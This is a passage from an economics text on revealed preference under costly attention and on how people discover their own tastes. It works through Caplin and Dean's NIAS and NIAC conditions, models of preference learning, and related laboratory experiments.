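Suppose she says "red" for 90 percent of red boxes and 60 percent of blue ones. When she says "red", the chance that the box is red is 0.9/(0.9 + 0.6), or 0.6. When she says "blue", the chance that it is blue is 0.4/(0.1 + 0.4), or 0.8.

The condition of no improving action switches (NIAS) requires that each action she takes is at least as good as any other available action b, given the revealed posterior:

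Σ γₐ(ω)u(a(ω)) ≥ Σ γₐ(ω)u(b(ω)).

With a prize of $1 for either colour, the player satisfies NIAS, because whichever colour she names is more likely to be right than the other. If the prize for correctly naming blue rises to $2 and her answers stay the same, she fails NIAS. When she says "red", she expects to win 0.6 × $1 = $0.60, but if she said "blue" on those same occasions, she would expect 0.4 × $2 = $0.80. No information cost can explain this failure, because she would need no further information to make the switch.

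### No improving attention cycles

NIAS concerns how she uses her information in one decision problem. The second condition, no improving attention cycles (NIAC), requires that she could not raise her total payoff across different problems by reassigning her information between them.

Suppose the player faces two problems with equally likely states. The prize for naming the right state is 1 in one problem and 2 in the other. She is right with probability 0.7 when the prize is 1 and 0.6 when it is 2, whatever the state. Both accuracies are above one half, so she passes NIAS. Her total payoff is

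1 × 0.7 + 2 × 0.6 = 1.9.

If she had used her better information for the larger prize, it would have been

1 × 0.6 + 2 × 0.7 = 2.0.

She therefore violates NIAC. Even if she found it tedious to look carefully, no single cost of doing so is consistent with both of her choices. When the prize was 1, the extra 0.1 of accuracy was worth 0.1 to her and she acquired it, so it can't have cost her more than 0.1. When the prize was 2, the same accuracy was worth 0.2 and she did without it, so it must have cost her at least 0.2.

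If the accuracies are reversed, so that she is right with probability 0.6 for the small prize and 0.7 for the large one, her total is 2.0. Swapping would lower it to 1.9, so she passes the test. She gave up 0.1 by not getting the better information for the small prize, so that information must cost at least 0.1 more than the worse information. She gained 0.2 by getting it for the large prize, so it costs at most 0.2 more. The economist can therefore place the extra cost between 0.1 and 0.2 without having seen her make any effort.

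With more than two problems, he has to check longer cycles too. For any sequence of problems A₁, A₂, …, with information structures π₁, π₂, …, NIAC requires

Σ G(Aⱼ, πⱼ) ≥ Σ G(Aⱼ, πⱼ₊₁),

where the last problem in the sequence receives the information from the first.

The player may know more than her answers reveal. Perhaps she is sometimes 60 percent sure and sometimes 80 percent sure that a box is red, and says "red" both times. The economist sees only the average, so the information structure he reconstructs is poorer than hers. But this won't lead him to conclude wrongly that she violates NIAC. David Blackwell proved that richer information is worth at least as much as poorer information in every decision problem, so if swapping the reconstructed structures would raise her total, swapping the true ones would raise it by at least as much.

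NIAC assumes that information costs her the same in both problems. If she was tired when she played for the large prize, or if those boxes were harder to judge, her accuracies could be 0.7 and 0.6 even though she was optimizing.

### Why the two conditions are enough

Caplin and Dean's main theorem is that, for a given prior and utility function, some attention cost function makes the data optimal if and only if the data satisfy NIAS and NIAC.

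One direction of the proof is straightforward. If she optimizes, then in each problem the information she chose is worth at least as much to her, net of cost, as the information she chose in the next problem would be. When the economist adds these inequalities around a cycle of problems, every cost appears once on each side and cancels, leaving NIAC.

For the other direction, Caplin and Dean treat the decision problems as buyers and the information structures as goods. NIAC implies that the goods are already assigned to the buyers in the way that maximizes total value. Tjalling Koopmans and Martin Beckmann showed in 1957 that for any such assignment there are prices at which no buyer would rather have a different good. Caplin and Dean use those prices as the attention costs, and give an infinite cost to every information structure that doesn't appear in the data. NIAS then ensures that the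 player's actions are best given her information.

In the reversed example, the economist can set the cost of the 0.6 information at 0 and the cost of the 0.7 information at 0.15. For the small prize, the 0.7 information is then worth 0.7 − 0.15 = 0.55 to her, less than 0.6. For the large prize, it is worth 1.4 − 0.15 = 1.25, more than 1.2. Any other cost between 0.1 and 0.2 for the 0.7 information would also work.

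The theorem leaves a lot open about how she learns. An economist can assume that more information never costs less, that she can choose between information structures at random, and that learning nothing costs nothing, without ruling out any data that satisfy NIAS and NIAC, much as assuming concavity rules out none in Afriat's theorem. The same two conditions also apply if she learns in several steps and decides after each one whether to continue, so her final choices don't show whether she learned in one step or several.

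The resemblance to Afriat's theorem goes deeper than this. The costs in the proof satisfy, for every problem j and every information structure l,

Kₗ − Kⱼ ≥ G(Aⱼ, πₗ) − G(Aⱼ, πⱼ).

In words, if other information would have raised her payoff in problem j, it must cost more than the information she used, by at least the gain in payoff. Afriat's inequalities also relate unknown numbers to known differences, but they use the prices of goods to solve for a shopper's utility, while the economist here knows the decision maker's utility and solves for the cost of information.

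Pattanayak and Krishnamurthy (2021), in *Unifying Classical and Bayesian Revealed Preference*, formalized this resemblance by proving that Caplin and Dean's theorem is equivalent to a set of Afriat-type inequalities in which budgets can be nonlinear, unlike those of a shopper who faces fixed prices. They also point out that the classical test checks for utility maximization given a known budget, while Caplin and Dean's checks for costly information acquisition given a utility function.

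GARP, the classical axiom, also uses less of the data than NIAC. It depends only on which basket a shopper's choices reveal to be better, not on how much better. Caplin and Dean (2013), in *Revealed Preference, Rational Inattention, and Costly Information Processing*, an early draft of the article, similarly explain NIAC as a rule that two information structures can't each be "revealed more costly" than the other. But they note that the economist also knows how much more costly one structure is than another, in units of utility, and that these amounts must be consistent too.

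### Counting red balls

In the working-paper version of the article, Caplin and Dean (2014) report three experiments with students at New York University. A screen showed 100 balls, each red or blue, and the state was the number of red ones. The students knew in advance how likely each state was. They had no time limit, so anyone willing to count the balls could be certain of the state. Each student faced four decision problems, 50 times apiece. The researchers paid each student $10 for turning up, plus the earnings from one of the 200 answers, drawn at random. A session took about 45 minutes.

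The simplest experiment had 46 subjects and tested whether people learn more when more is at stake. The screen had 49 or 51 red balls, with equal probability, and the prize for the right answer was $2, $10, $20 or $30. For this design, NIAC requires only that accuracy doesn't fall as the prize rises. Accuracy rose from 62 percent for the $2 prize to 77 percent for the $30 prize, and every step up was statistically significant except the one from $10 to $20. Of the subjects, 83 percent had no significant violation of NIAC, and only one significantly violated NIAS.

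These results count against models in which people receive the same information whatever the stakes. They also count against models in which people always use their full capacity for attention, because they would have none to spare for the larger prize.

The cost of the extra accuracy is harder to estimate. If the pooled figures described one person who cared only about expected dollars, the additional 15 percentage points would have been worth $0.30 to her for the $2 prize, where she did without them, and $4.50 for the $30 prize, where she acquired them. Their cost would lie somewhere in that wide range. Since each answer had only a 1 in 200 chance of counting, the cost per screen would be between 0.15 and 2.25 cents.

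In another experiment, with about 45 subjects, Caplin and Dean looked for an effect that ordinary models of random choice rule out. The screen again showed 49 or 51 red balls. Subjects first chose between a safe option that paid 23 in either state and an option that paid 21 if there were 49 red balls and 25 if there were 51, so they had little reason to count. The researchers then added a third option that paid well for 49 red balls and badly for 51. In the most extreme version, it paid 40 for 49 red balls and nothing for 51.

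The new option made it worthwhile to find out how many balls were red. Someone who counted 51 red balls would then want the option that paid 25, which she might otherwise have ignored. When there were 51 red balls, subjects chose that option 23 percent of the time before the new option was added and 39 percent after the most extreme version was added. In a standard random utility model, a person draws a utility function at random and picks the option it ranks highest, so adding an option can't make people choose any of the others more often. An economist who relied on such a model might have concluded that the subjects had come to like the 25 more, although they had only become better at noticing when they would get it.

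The remaining experiment, with 24 subjects, tested whether people learn about what matters most to them. The screen had 29, 31, 69 or 71 red balls. In one problem, telling 29 from 31 was worth 10 and telling 69 from 71 was worth only 1. In another, the values were reversed. Subjects were right 72.8 percent of the time about the pair that mattered more and 64.9 percent about the other. The pooled data satisfied all six inequalities that NIAC implies for pairs of problems, though only three of the differences were significant at the 5 percent level.

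Across the experiments, 75 percent of subjects had no significant violation of either condition, but with 50 noisy answers per problem, the test could miss a violation. More reassuringly, subjects in the experiment with rising prizes lost little money through their violations, and clearly less than simulated subjects who answered at random. Caplin and Dean don't claim that people allocate attention rationally in all circumstances.

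### What the chooser already knows

The subjects in these experiments learned how many red balls were on a screen. They already knew that they preferred $30 to nothing, as the theory requires. A person who follows the model uses her utility function u after every signal to work out which action is best. In terms of the four claims about learning a preference, she learns the state. Caplin and Dean describe her at the outset as unaware of the consequences of her options, not as unsure how much she would like them.

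In most of the working paper, Caplin and Dean also assume that the economist knows the utility function and the prior, and their main theorem takes both as given. They relax this assumption in an extension, but only the economist lacks the knowledge there, so the extension is not a model of a person who doesn't know her own preferences.

In one of Caplin and Dean's examples, the prizes are an apple and a pear, and the economist doesn't know which the chooser likes more. The left box holds an apple in state 1 and a pear in state 2, and the right box holds the reverse. A third box always holds an apple. When she can open any of the three, she always finds out the state and opens whichever of the left and right boxes holds the apple. When she can open only the left or the right box, she always opens the left one, so she gets a pear in state 2.

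The economist can infer from her choices among three boxes that she doesn't prefer pears, because she knew the state and could have taken one. If she isn't indifferent, she prefers apples. In that case, finding out the state must have cost her nothing, because the third box would have given her an apple without any effort. But then she should also have found out the state when there were two boxes, and always taken an apple. No cost of information can explain her behaviour unless she is indifferent between the fruits. The economist has learned a good deal about her preferences from choices in which she was learning only where the apples were.

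In the 2013 draft, Caplin and Dean suggest that the economist can measure an unknown utility function by offering the person prizes that don't depend on the state and seeing which she picks. This works only if she knows how much she likes the prizes. If she had never eaten a pear, he would be measuring her guess about how much she would like one.

The search models are more ambiguous, because they don't specify what happens when a person examines an option. She might read the label on a cheese, or she might taste it and find out how much she likes it. The equations are the same either way, so the models allow her to discover her tastes, but only if she learns how much she likes a cheese from the first bite rather than gradually. If she swaps brie for cheddar, eats the cheddar for a week, misses the brie and goes back to it, she has made a reversal that the models rule out. In the experiment,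 the options were sums of money, so the students had no tastes to discover.

So the experiments are good evidence that people learn before they choose, and that they learn more when they have more to gain from it, but not that they learn their own preferences. They also show that an economist who ignores this learning will misread what people want.

### Treating her own taste as the state

The mathematics allows the state to be a fact about the chooser, such as whether she likes blue cheese, rather than a fact about boxes or balls. Her prior would then be her belief about her own taste, and the information structure would describe what she can learn from a label, a photograph or a small sample. Her utility function would rank amounts of enjoyment, which she knows she wants more of. Stigler and Becker similarly held people's utility from music appreciation fixed and let their skill at producing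 that appreciation vary.

Under this reinterpretation, the theorem applies to a person who discovers her tastes, and NIAS and NIAC would test whether she does so efficiently. The data are hard to get because the economist needs to know how often she chooses each option in each state. Here the state is her taste, so he has to know it while she does not.

Suppose 200 shoppers have never eaten blue cheese and know that half of them would like it. Buying it is worth 1 to a shopper who likes it and −1 to one who doesn't, and not buying is worth 0. After each shopper tries a crumb, 110 buy the cheese: 80 who would like it and 30 who would not. Of the buyers, 73 percent like the cheese, so buying was a good bet. Of the 90 who refused, only 22 percent would have liked it, so refusing was a good bet too. The shoppers therefore satisfy NIAS, and they evidently learned something from the crumb.

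But an economist at the till sees only that 110 of 200 shoppers bought the cheese. The buyers could be 55 who like it and 55 who don't, in which case the shoppers learned nothing from the crumb. They could also be all 100 who like it and 10 who don't, in which case the shoppers would have learned their tastes almost perfectly. He can't work out the revealed posteriors, so he can't test either condition. Caplin and Dean's extension to unknown utility doesn't help, because it still requires him to observe the state.

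The data also have to cover many draws of the state. In the experiments with coloured balls, a new state came up on each of the 50 screens. But a shopper's taste for blue cheese doesn't change from one trial to the next, and she can discover it only once. The economist can pool different shoppers, as in this example, but he then has to assume that they started with the same beliefs and found learning equally hard.

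In a laboratory, an experimenter can avoid these problems with induced values, payoffs he attaches to options so that he knows what each is worth to the subject. He could decide in secret that blue tokens are worth $2 to one subject and nothing to another, let them sample a few, and see what they choose. He would know each subject's "taste", and he could draw a new one for every round. *Search and Satisficing* was close to this, since the researchers knew what every sum was worth and the students had to work it out. Such an experiment could show how well people find out an unknown payoff, but not that they have unknown tastes of their own, because the experimenter assigned the tastes.

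Outside the laboratory, people rarely know someone's taste before she does. A doctor with allergy test results comes close, because he may know that walnuts will make a patient ill before she has ever eaten one. For ordinary likes and dislikes, the best an economist can usually do is wait. He could ask the 200 shoppers again after they had all eaten blue cheese for six months, and count those who then liked it as having liked it from the start. But eating it for that long may have given some of them the taste. To use their later answers as the missing data, he has to assume that the taste existed before they discovered it, which is what he wanted to test.

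## How economists model the discovery of tastes

In *Rational Individual Behavior in Markets and Social Choice Processes* (1996), Charles Plott proposed the discovered preference hypothesis. It holds that people have coherent preferences before they discover them, but that their choices express those preferences only after enough practice, feedback and incentive. Other economists, some of them before Plott, have modeled the idea with equations that show which tastes a sensible person would and would not discover.

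### Plott's three stages

Someone new to a task knows little about her surroundings or where her actions may lead. In this first stage, her choices are purposeful but impulsive and erratic. In the second stage, repetition and real gains and losses make her choices more stable, and they reflect her underlying preferences. In the third, she also takes into account that other people choose rationally.

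Suppose a shopper starts going to cheese auctions. At first she bids arbitrary amounts. After she has taken several cheeses home and eaten them, she knows what a blue cheese is worth to her and stops bidding when the price reaches that amount. Later she watches the dealers, and if people who have tasted the batch drop out early, she infers that it is poor.

A person may learn what blue cheese is worth to her, how an auction works, or what the dealers know. Only the first concerns her own tastes, and the other two are facts about the world. Braga and Starmer (2005), in *Preference Anomalies, Preference Elicitation and the Discovered Preference Hypothesis*, call learning about one's tastes "value learning" and the other kind "institutional learning". Plott's discovered preference hypothesis covers both, so a person whose choices become more consistent with practice may have learned nothing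 about what she likes.

The hypothesis adds experience to revealed preference theory. Samuelson and Afriat gave every purchase equal weight as evidence of a shopper's preferences, whereas Plott gives more weight to purchases she makes after practice. If the bread-and-cheese shopper breaks the weak axiom, an economist who follows Plott can attribute her earlier purchase to inexperience and predict that her later purchases will be consistent with each other. This requires knowing the order of her purchases, which the classical test ignores. In *Revealing preference discovery*, Ferreira and Gravel (2025) therefore work out what theories of preference discovery imply for a dated record of choices.

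Plott can blame any violation on too little practice unless he says beforehand how much is enough. Cubitt, Starmer and Sugden (2001), in *Discovered preferences and the experimental evidence of violations of expected utility theory*, point out that his hypothesis appears to protect the standard theory of choice under risk from experiments that contradict it. Bruni and Sugden (2007), in *The road not taken*, trace similar, earlier arguments to Vilfredo Pareto, who wanted an economics of rational choice that did not depend on psychology.

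The psychologist Daniel Kahneman made a different objection in a published comment on Plott's paper, as Sugden recounts in *Daniel Kahneman and the concept of the true self* (2024). He argued that Plott used psychology only to explain departures from rational choice, as if rational choice needed no explanation. Kahneman compared this to a study of eyesight that explains illusions but takes accurate vision for granted. People use blur to judge distance, which helps them judge correctly on a clear day but makes them overestimate distances in fog. By analogy, Plott needs to explain how practice brings people's choices into line with their preferences. The formal models provide part of that explanation, since they specify what a person learns each time she consumes something.

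### Utility with an unknown parameter

In 1975, Richard Cyert and Morris DeGroot published a model of how people discover their tastes, which they called adaptive utility. A person in the model is unsure of her own taste, θ, as well as of the state of the world. When she consumes something, she notices how much she enjoys it and uses Bayes' rule to update the probability she gives each possible taste.

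It follows that she should sometimes choose an option that she expects to enjoy less, because of what she will learn from it. Suppose a familiar cheese is worth 5 to her each time she eats it. An untried cheese is worth 8 with probability 0.3 and otherwise 2, and one taste will settle which. She eats one cheese per period. The untried cheese has an expected value of

0.3 × 8 + 0.7 × 2 = 3.8,

so trying it costs her 1.2 on average in the first period. Afterwards she eats whichever cheese is better, which is worth

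0.3 × 8 + 0.7 × 5 = 5.9

per period on average, or 0.9 more than the familiar cheese. With two periods left, she pays 1.2 to gain 0.9, so she shouldn't try it. With three, she gains 1.8 and comes out ahead by 0.6.

If the probability that she will like the new cheese is only 0.1, she expects to lose 2.4 in the period she tries it and gain 0.3 in each later period. She needs eight later periods to make up the loss, so she is indifferent with nine periods left, including the one in which she tries it, and gains only with ten or more.

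In general, with probability p and n periods left, trying the cheese costs 3 − 6p and gains 3p in each of the n − 1 later periods. She should try it if

3p(n − 1) > 3 − 6p, which simplifies to p > 1/(n + 1).

If she is going to try it at all, she should try it immediately, because waiting leaves her fewer periods to benefit from it.

Cyert and DeGroot take the person's beliefs about her own taste as given and derive what she should do. An observer who knows the values in the example can partly work backward from her choice to her beliefs. If she tries the cheese with five periods left, she must think the chance she'll like it is at least 1 in 6. But if he doesn't know the values, he can infer little from the purchase, since someone who already loved the cheese would also have bought it.

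### What an observer can recover

To find out whether a person is unsure of her tastes, an economist needs to observe more than her choices between single items. In 1979, David Kreps proposed studying how people rank menus from which they will choose later. If a shopper would rather have both brie and cheddar on tomorrow's menu than either alone, she must think she might want either. Kreps showed that, under certain conditions, an economist can describe her as if she had a list of possible future utility functions and expected to learn which was hers before choosing from the menu.

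In Kreps's model, the decision maker doesn't know which utility function is hers, but she finds out regardless of what she does in the meantime. In *Learning the Krepsian State* (2016), Evan Piermont, Norio Takeoka and Roee Teper instead make what she learns depend on what she consumes. Once she has consumed several things, she knows her relative preference between them. She may stay unsure about things she hasn't tried, but what she has learned can rule out some tastes and so change her guesses about them. The paper gives conditions under which an observer can represent her choices of consumption and menus as those of someone whose information at each date depends on her past consumption.

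In *Preference discovery and experimentation*, Cooke (2017) models a person who learns an object's utility by consuming it, then uses that knowledge to choose from the next menu. The observer sees how she ranks pairs, each made up of a lottery over things to consume now and a menu to choose from afterwards. Cooke proves that these rankings are enough to identify both the tastes the person thinks she might have and how she learns about them.

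Suppose the shopper in the cheese example has two days left and the probability is 0.3. The economist sets tomorrow's menu and can give her a bonus, measured in units of utility, for eating the new cheese today. If tomorrow's menu has only the familiar cheese, she can't use what she learns today, and she needs a bonus of 1.2. If it has both cheeses, the information is worth 0.9 to her, so a bonus of 0.3 is enough. A shopper who already knew how much she liked the new cheese would need the same bonus with either menu, because tasting it would not affect what she chose tomorrow. The drop of 0.9 therefore shows that this shopper is unsure of her taste.

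The value a shopper places on finding out how much she likes a new cheese doesn't yet show what she believes about it. If the familiar cheese on tomorrow's menu is worth 5 to her, the information is worth 0.9 whether she sees a 0.3 chance that the new cheese is worth 8 or a 0.9 chance that it is worth 6. The economist can tell these beliefs apart by replacing the familiar cheese with another familiar one worth 6. Under the first belief, she now has a 0.3 chance of gaining 2, so the information is worth 0.6. Under the second, it is worth nothing, because the new cheese can't be better than the familiar one. If the economist finds a value of 0.6, and knows that she considers only two values possible, he can work out that they are 8 and 2 and that she gives the higher one a probability of 0.3.

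Earlier economists mostly inferred uncertainty about taste from people's desire to keep their options open. Cooke shows that experimentation, choosing something partly to learn from it, also reveals some of this uncertainty. But an economist can infer from these choices only what a shopper believes about her taste, not whether she would like a cheese she hasn't tried. If she is wrongly certain that she would hate it, she sees nothing to learn from trying it, and her choices will look the same as those of someone who has tried it and does hate it.

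### Tastes that stay undiscovered

By the rule p > 1/(n + 1), a shopper with eight periods left won't try a cheese that she has less than a 1 in 9 chance of liking. If she had more periods left, she would try cheeses she was less likely to like, but only up to a point if she is impatient. Suppose she values each period 10 percent less than the one before. Even if she lived forever, all her future periods together would count only as much as nine present ones (0.9 + 0.81 + 0.729 and so on). She would act as if she had ten periods left, including the current one, and would never try a cheese that she had less than a 1 in 11 chance of liking.

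She is also less likely to discover a new taste if she is happy with what she has. If the familiar cheese were worth 7 to her instead of 5, and she had a 0.3 chance of liking the new one, trying it would lower her expected value by 3.2 in the first period and raise it by only 0.3 in each later period. She would need at least twelve periods for the trial to be worthwhile, compared with three before.

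Even when shoppers reason correctly about whether to try something new, errors of pessimism last longer than errors of optimism. Suppose 200 shoppers buy a familiar cheese worth 5 to each of them, and a new cheese would be worth 8 to half of them and 2 to the rest. Each shopper's first impression of whether she would like the new cheese is right nine times in ten. This leaves 100 hopeful shoppers, who have a 0.9 chance of liking it, and 100 doubtful ones, who have a 0.1 chance. With eight periods left, all the hopeful shoppers try it. Ten are disappointed and return to the familiar cheese, having lost 3 each. None of the doubtful shoppers try it, so the ten who would have liked it never find out, and each loses 3 in every period, or 24 in all.

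The shoppers start with ten overestimates and ten underestimates of how much they will like a product. After one period only the underestimates remain, because a shopper who expects too much buys the product and learns she was wrong, while one who expects too little doesn't buy it and so doesn't find out.

Delaney, Jacobson and Moenig (2017), in *Preference Discovery*, reach a starker result for a less sophisticated consumer. She has a single guess about each good and doesn't consider that it might be wrong. Different goods are available at different times, so if she lives long enough, she tries every good she doesn't expect to dislike and learns to value it correctly. She never tries the goods she expects to dislike. An earlier version of the paper, *Discovered Preferences for Risky and Non-Risky Goods* (Jacobson, Delaney and Moenig, 2014), adds that people are also more likely to misjudge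 goods they rarely encounter or whose outcomes vary.

The two kinds of consumer would react differently to being made to try what they had avoided. The 100 doubtful shoppers expect the cheese to be worth 2.6 on average. If they all had to eat it, ten would get 8 and ninety would get 2, which averages 2.6, so they would not be pleasantly surprised on average. Delaney and colleagues predict that experienced consumers, by contrast, will tend to be pleasantly surprised, because their untested guesses are too low on average. An experimenter could therefore learn something about how far people allow for their own ignorance by giving them foods they have always refused.

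### Goods that always come together

So far the shopper has eaten one cheese at a time and known at once how much she liked it. Della Lena and colleagues, whose consumer estimates a fixed value for each good from her enjoyment, let her consume several goods at once and notice only how much she enjoys the whole. If xᵢ is the amount of good i in the bundle and βᵢ is what a unit of it is worth to her, her enjoyment is

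u = α + Σ xᵢβᵢ + ε,

where α is a baseline that she knows and ε is random variation, such as her mood that day.

Suppose a consumer has only ever eaten a certain cheese with an equal portion of chutney, and that the plate is worth 10 to her. The cheese may be worth 8 and the chutney 2, or the other way round, or each may be worth 5. Eating more of these plates would improve only her estimate of the total. To learn how it divides between the two, she needs a plate with different proportions. What she learns therefore depends on both how many meals she has had and how the amounts of the goods varied together across them.

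When the proportions do vary, the consumer estimates the values by ordinary least squares, choosing the values that best predict her past enjoyment. After each meal, she compares her enjoyment with what she expected and uses the difference to revise her estimates. How much she revises the estimate for each good depends on the combinations of goods she has eaten.

For example, suppose the cheese and the chutney are each worth 5, with a baseline of 0. The shopper eats the cheese alone on a good day and gets 8 from it, then the chutney alone on a bad day and gets 2, and finally both together on an ordinary day and gets 10. She concludes that the cheese is worth 8 and the chutney 2, which fits all three meals exactly. The table shows how one more meal on an ordinary day would change her estimates.

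| Next meal | She expects | She gets | New estimate for cheese | New estimate for chutney |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 cheese | 8 | 5 | 6.80 | 2.60 |
| 1 chutney | 2 | 5 | 7.40 | 3.20 |
| 1 cheese, 1 chutney | 10 | 10 | 8.00 | 2.00 |
| 1 cheese, 1.5 chutney | 11 | 12.5 | 8.12 | 2.46 |
| 1 cheese, 3 chutney | 14 | 20 | 7.65 | 3.76 |

Suppose a consumer has eaten cheese and chutney together, and then eats the cheese alone. If it disappoints her, she raises her estimate of the chutney, because more of her enjoyment of the two together must have come from it. Trying one good can also change her estimate of another that she has never eaten with it. In one of Della Lena and colleagues' examples, the consumer has tried each of four goods alone, and has also tried the first with the second, the second with the third, and the third with the fourth. If she then enjoys the first good by 1 more than she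 expected, she raises her estimate of it by about 0.38, lowers her estimate of the second by 0.15, raises that of the third by 0.06 and lowers that of the fourth by 0.03.

Della Lena and colleagues prove that, by their measure, she learns fastest when she meets each good on its own and all of them equally often. The measure is the expected total of the squared errors in her estimates. They scale every bundle so that the squares of its amounts add up to 1, since otherwise she could learn more just by eating larger portions. With n goods, t meals and random variation of variance σ², the expected total is then at least

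σ²n²/t,

and single goods in equal numbers reach this minimum.

Each meal gives a diner one unit of information, which is divided among n independent questions about her tastes. With two goods, the questions could be how much she likes the cheese and the chutney together and how much more she likes one than the other. With λ units of information, the expected squared error of an answer is σ²/λ. After t meals the units add up to t, and the sum of the errors is smallest when every question gets an equal share, t/n. If she eats ten meals, five of each good alone, the errors total 0.4σ². If eight of the ten are equal mixtures and she eats each good alone only once, one question gets 9 units and the other gets 1, so the total is about 1.11σ², nearly three times as large.

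This result relies on the assumption that the enjoyment from different goods adds up. Someone who likes crackers only with cheese would never find that out by eating them separately. Della Lena and colleagues allow for such combinations in an appendix by treating each combination as another thing to learn about.

### How a provider can steer beliefs

The shopper's estimates depend on which foods she eats together, so whoever chooses her meals can influence those estimates. In the example, she overrates the cheese by 3 and underrates the chutney by 3. If a seller who knows this keeps serving her the two in equal portions, the errors cancel and she gets, on average, exactly what she expects. She then has no reason to revise either estimate, and he can keep selling her the cheese as if it were worth 8.

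He can even make the error larger by serving one and a half portions of chutney with the cheese. She then enjoys the plate more than she expected. The extra pleasure comes from the chutney, but the mixture is balanced enough that she attributes some of it to the cheese, and her estimate of the cheese rises from 8 to 8.12. With three portions, she can tell where the pleasure came from, and both estimates move towards the truth.

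A provider who knows nothing about a consumer's tastes can still use her past consumption to speed up or slow down her learning. To slow it down, he offers the combination she has had most often, which mainly adds to what she already knows best. After the three meals in the example, she has 3 units of information about cheese and chutney together and 1 about the difference between them. Another equal mixture, scaled as above, brings these to 4 and 1. To speed up her learning, he would offer a bundle that varies the difference, which brings them to 3 and 2 instead. Taken literally, that bundle contains a negative amount of chutney, which makes sense if the amounts are departures from a usual recipe. Otherwise, he can approximate it by favouring goods that she has seldom had with the others. Della Lena and colleagues compare the slow method to recommendation systems that keep promoting what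 is already popular.

Whether a seller wants a consumer to learn her tastes depends on his profits. Della Lena and colleagues consider a monopolist who sells to her in two periods and always charges what she thinks the product is worth. If later profits matter enough to him and her enjoyment has little random variation, he compares the profit on the product she overrates with the profit he could make on his best product if she knew its true value. Suppose all his products cost the same to make and she overrates his cheese, valuing it at 8. He protects her mistake if his best product is really worth 7 to her, but helps her discover it if that product is worth 9.

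The seller has a great deal of power in these results, partly because the consumer takes whatever bundle he offers and never arranges a test of her own. Cooke's consumer, who chooses partly to learn, might pay extra to eat the cheese without the chutney. The seller in the model also has to know the consumer's true tastes better than she does to make her errors cancel out. Della Lena and colleagues mention Microsoft's bundling of its Internet Explorer browser with Windows, which may have kept users from judging the browser on its own, but they offer this as an illustration, not a test of the model.

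The model also shows that a person's valuations can change while her underlying taste stays the same. If asked, the shopper would value the chutney at 2 before she ate the cheese alone and at 2.6 afterwards, although she had eaten no chutney in between and its true value to her had stayed at 5. Della Lena and colleagues note that psychologists often associate such shifts with constructed preferences.

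## What experiments show about learning by experience

According to the models, people who learn what they like only by trying things will leave some of their tastes undiscovered and will be too pessimistic about whatever they haven't tried. To test this, Delaney and colleagues gave made-up goods induced values and tracked which values each subject discovered.

### Invented fruit

In February 2018, 646 people in the United States completed the experiment through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online market for small paid tasks. Each subject played 10 or 20 rounds, with 3 or 6 units of money to spend in each. Every item cost 1 unit of money. Bread was always available and earned the subject 65 points per item. Of ten fruits with fictional names, five were available in about a quarter of the rounds and five in about half. Each fruit had a fixed value to the subject of between 50 and 80 points,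 but at first she saw only a guess, which was off by a random amount of up to 25 points for some subjects and up to 49 for others. Once she bought a fruit, the software showed her its true value. If she took a guess below 65 at face value, she had to give up points she could have earned from bread to check it. A thousand points were worth a dollar, and the average subject earned $4.80 from her choices.

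By round 20, subjects had tried about 87 percent of the goods on average, and this share had leveled off. Half of those with 20 rounds tried everything, compared with 16 percent of those with 10. Subjects were more likely to have tried a fruit if they had guessed a high value for it, if the other goods looked less attractive, or if they had more to spend. A fruit that appeared in half the rounds was about 11 percentage points more likely to have been tasted than one that appeared in a quarter.

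Subjects also became pessimistic. Their initial guesses were right on average, but after 20 rounds their beliefs were too low by about 2 points across all goods, and by about 15 points for the goods they had never tried.

The participants did not plan very well, though. Those with 20 rounds tried no more fruits in the first round than those with 10, although they had more to gain from tasting early.

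Delaney and colleagues assume, without testing it, that people have to learn their preferences by experience. They show how people explore when trying things costs them something. Their design also makes discovery unusually easy, because one purchase is enough to learn a value exactly and the software records it. Real diners forget what they liked, and a dish is better on some days than on others.

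### Paying to find out

People who bid on new food products in laboratory auctions often pay very high premiums. Shogren, List and Hayes compared two explanations in *Preference Learning in Consecutive Experimental Auctions*. Bidders may be excited by the novelty of the experiment, or they may want to learn how an unfamiliar food fits in with the things they already like.

Researchers had people bid in four consecutive auctions for candy bars, mangos and irradiated meat, which differ in familiarity. If the novelty of the auction raised bids, it should have raised them even for candy bars. The researchers concluded that people bid more for unfamiliar food mainly because they wanted to learn about it, and that the novelty of the experiment did not by itself inflate bids.

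In Cooke's model, a shopper likewise accepts a worse meal today because what she learns will help her choose tomorrow. The auctions are decent evidence that people regard their tastes for unfamiliar food as unsettled. But someone who bids on irradiated meat may also want to learn about the meat itself, not just whether she likes it. Her bid shows that she thought there was something to find out, but not whether she already had a settled taste to discover.

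### Gambles with and without feedback

Plott's hypothesis requires feedback as well as practice, and experimenters have given people practice without feedback on the Allais paradox. Suppose a person chooses between $30 for certain and an 80 percent chance of $40, and then between a 25 percent chance of $30 and a 20 percent chance of $40. The second pair is the same as the first with every probability divided by four. In expected utility theory, the value of each option is the utility of the prize multiplied by its probability, so dividing both probabilities by four can't change which option is better. Yet many people take the sure $30 in the first choice and the 20 percent chance of $40 in the second.

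Van de Kuilen and Wakker (2006), in *Learning in the Allais Paradox*, tested whether this inconsistency fades. Each participant chose between a safer and a riskier gamble in fifteen related pairs. Some participants received feedback and others did not. Choices moved towards expected utility theory when participants could learn from both thought and experience, and less so when they could only think.

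In a later experiment, 62 people made repeated choices that showed how much weight they gave to each probability. In expected utility theory, the weight equals the probability, so a graph of one against the other is a straight line. People typically give too much weight to small chances and too little to large ones, which bends the line. The weights moved significantly closer to a straight line among people who saw the result of each gamble immediately after choosing, but not among those who made repeated choices without seeing the results.

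So feedback matters, as Plott said, but it is less clear what the participants learned. They already knew that they liked money, and watching a gamble doesn't teach anyone how much she likes $40. A participant who sees a 20 percent chance fail about four times in five may get a better feel for what 20 percent means, which is a fact about the world. She may also learn how much it hurts to lose after turning down a sure thing, which is closer to a taste, and her choices could look the same whichever of these she learned.

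The movement was an improvement if her underlying preferences obey expected utility theory, but that is part of what Plott's supporters are trying to establish. If she cares about certainty for its own sake, the same record could show that a run of gambles wore that preference away.

### Experienced traders

People tend to ask more for something they own (their willingness to accept) than they would pay to get it (their willingness to pay). Economists call this reluctance to give up what one has the endowment effect. It also appears when people swap goods without money. Engelmann and Hollard (2010), in *Reconsidering the Effect of Market Experience on the "Endowment Effect"*, note that participants in simple exchange experiments trade away what they were given less often than standard demand theory predicts. But the economist John List, who studied sportscard traders, found that the most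 experienced dealers in a well-functioning market did not have this reluctance. The gap between asking and buying prices was smallest for those who had traded most.

List concluded that experience itself played a significant role in removing the effect. He had also tested another possible explanation, that people who hate parting with their cards are unlikely to last long as dealers.

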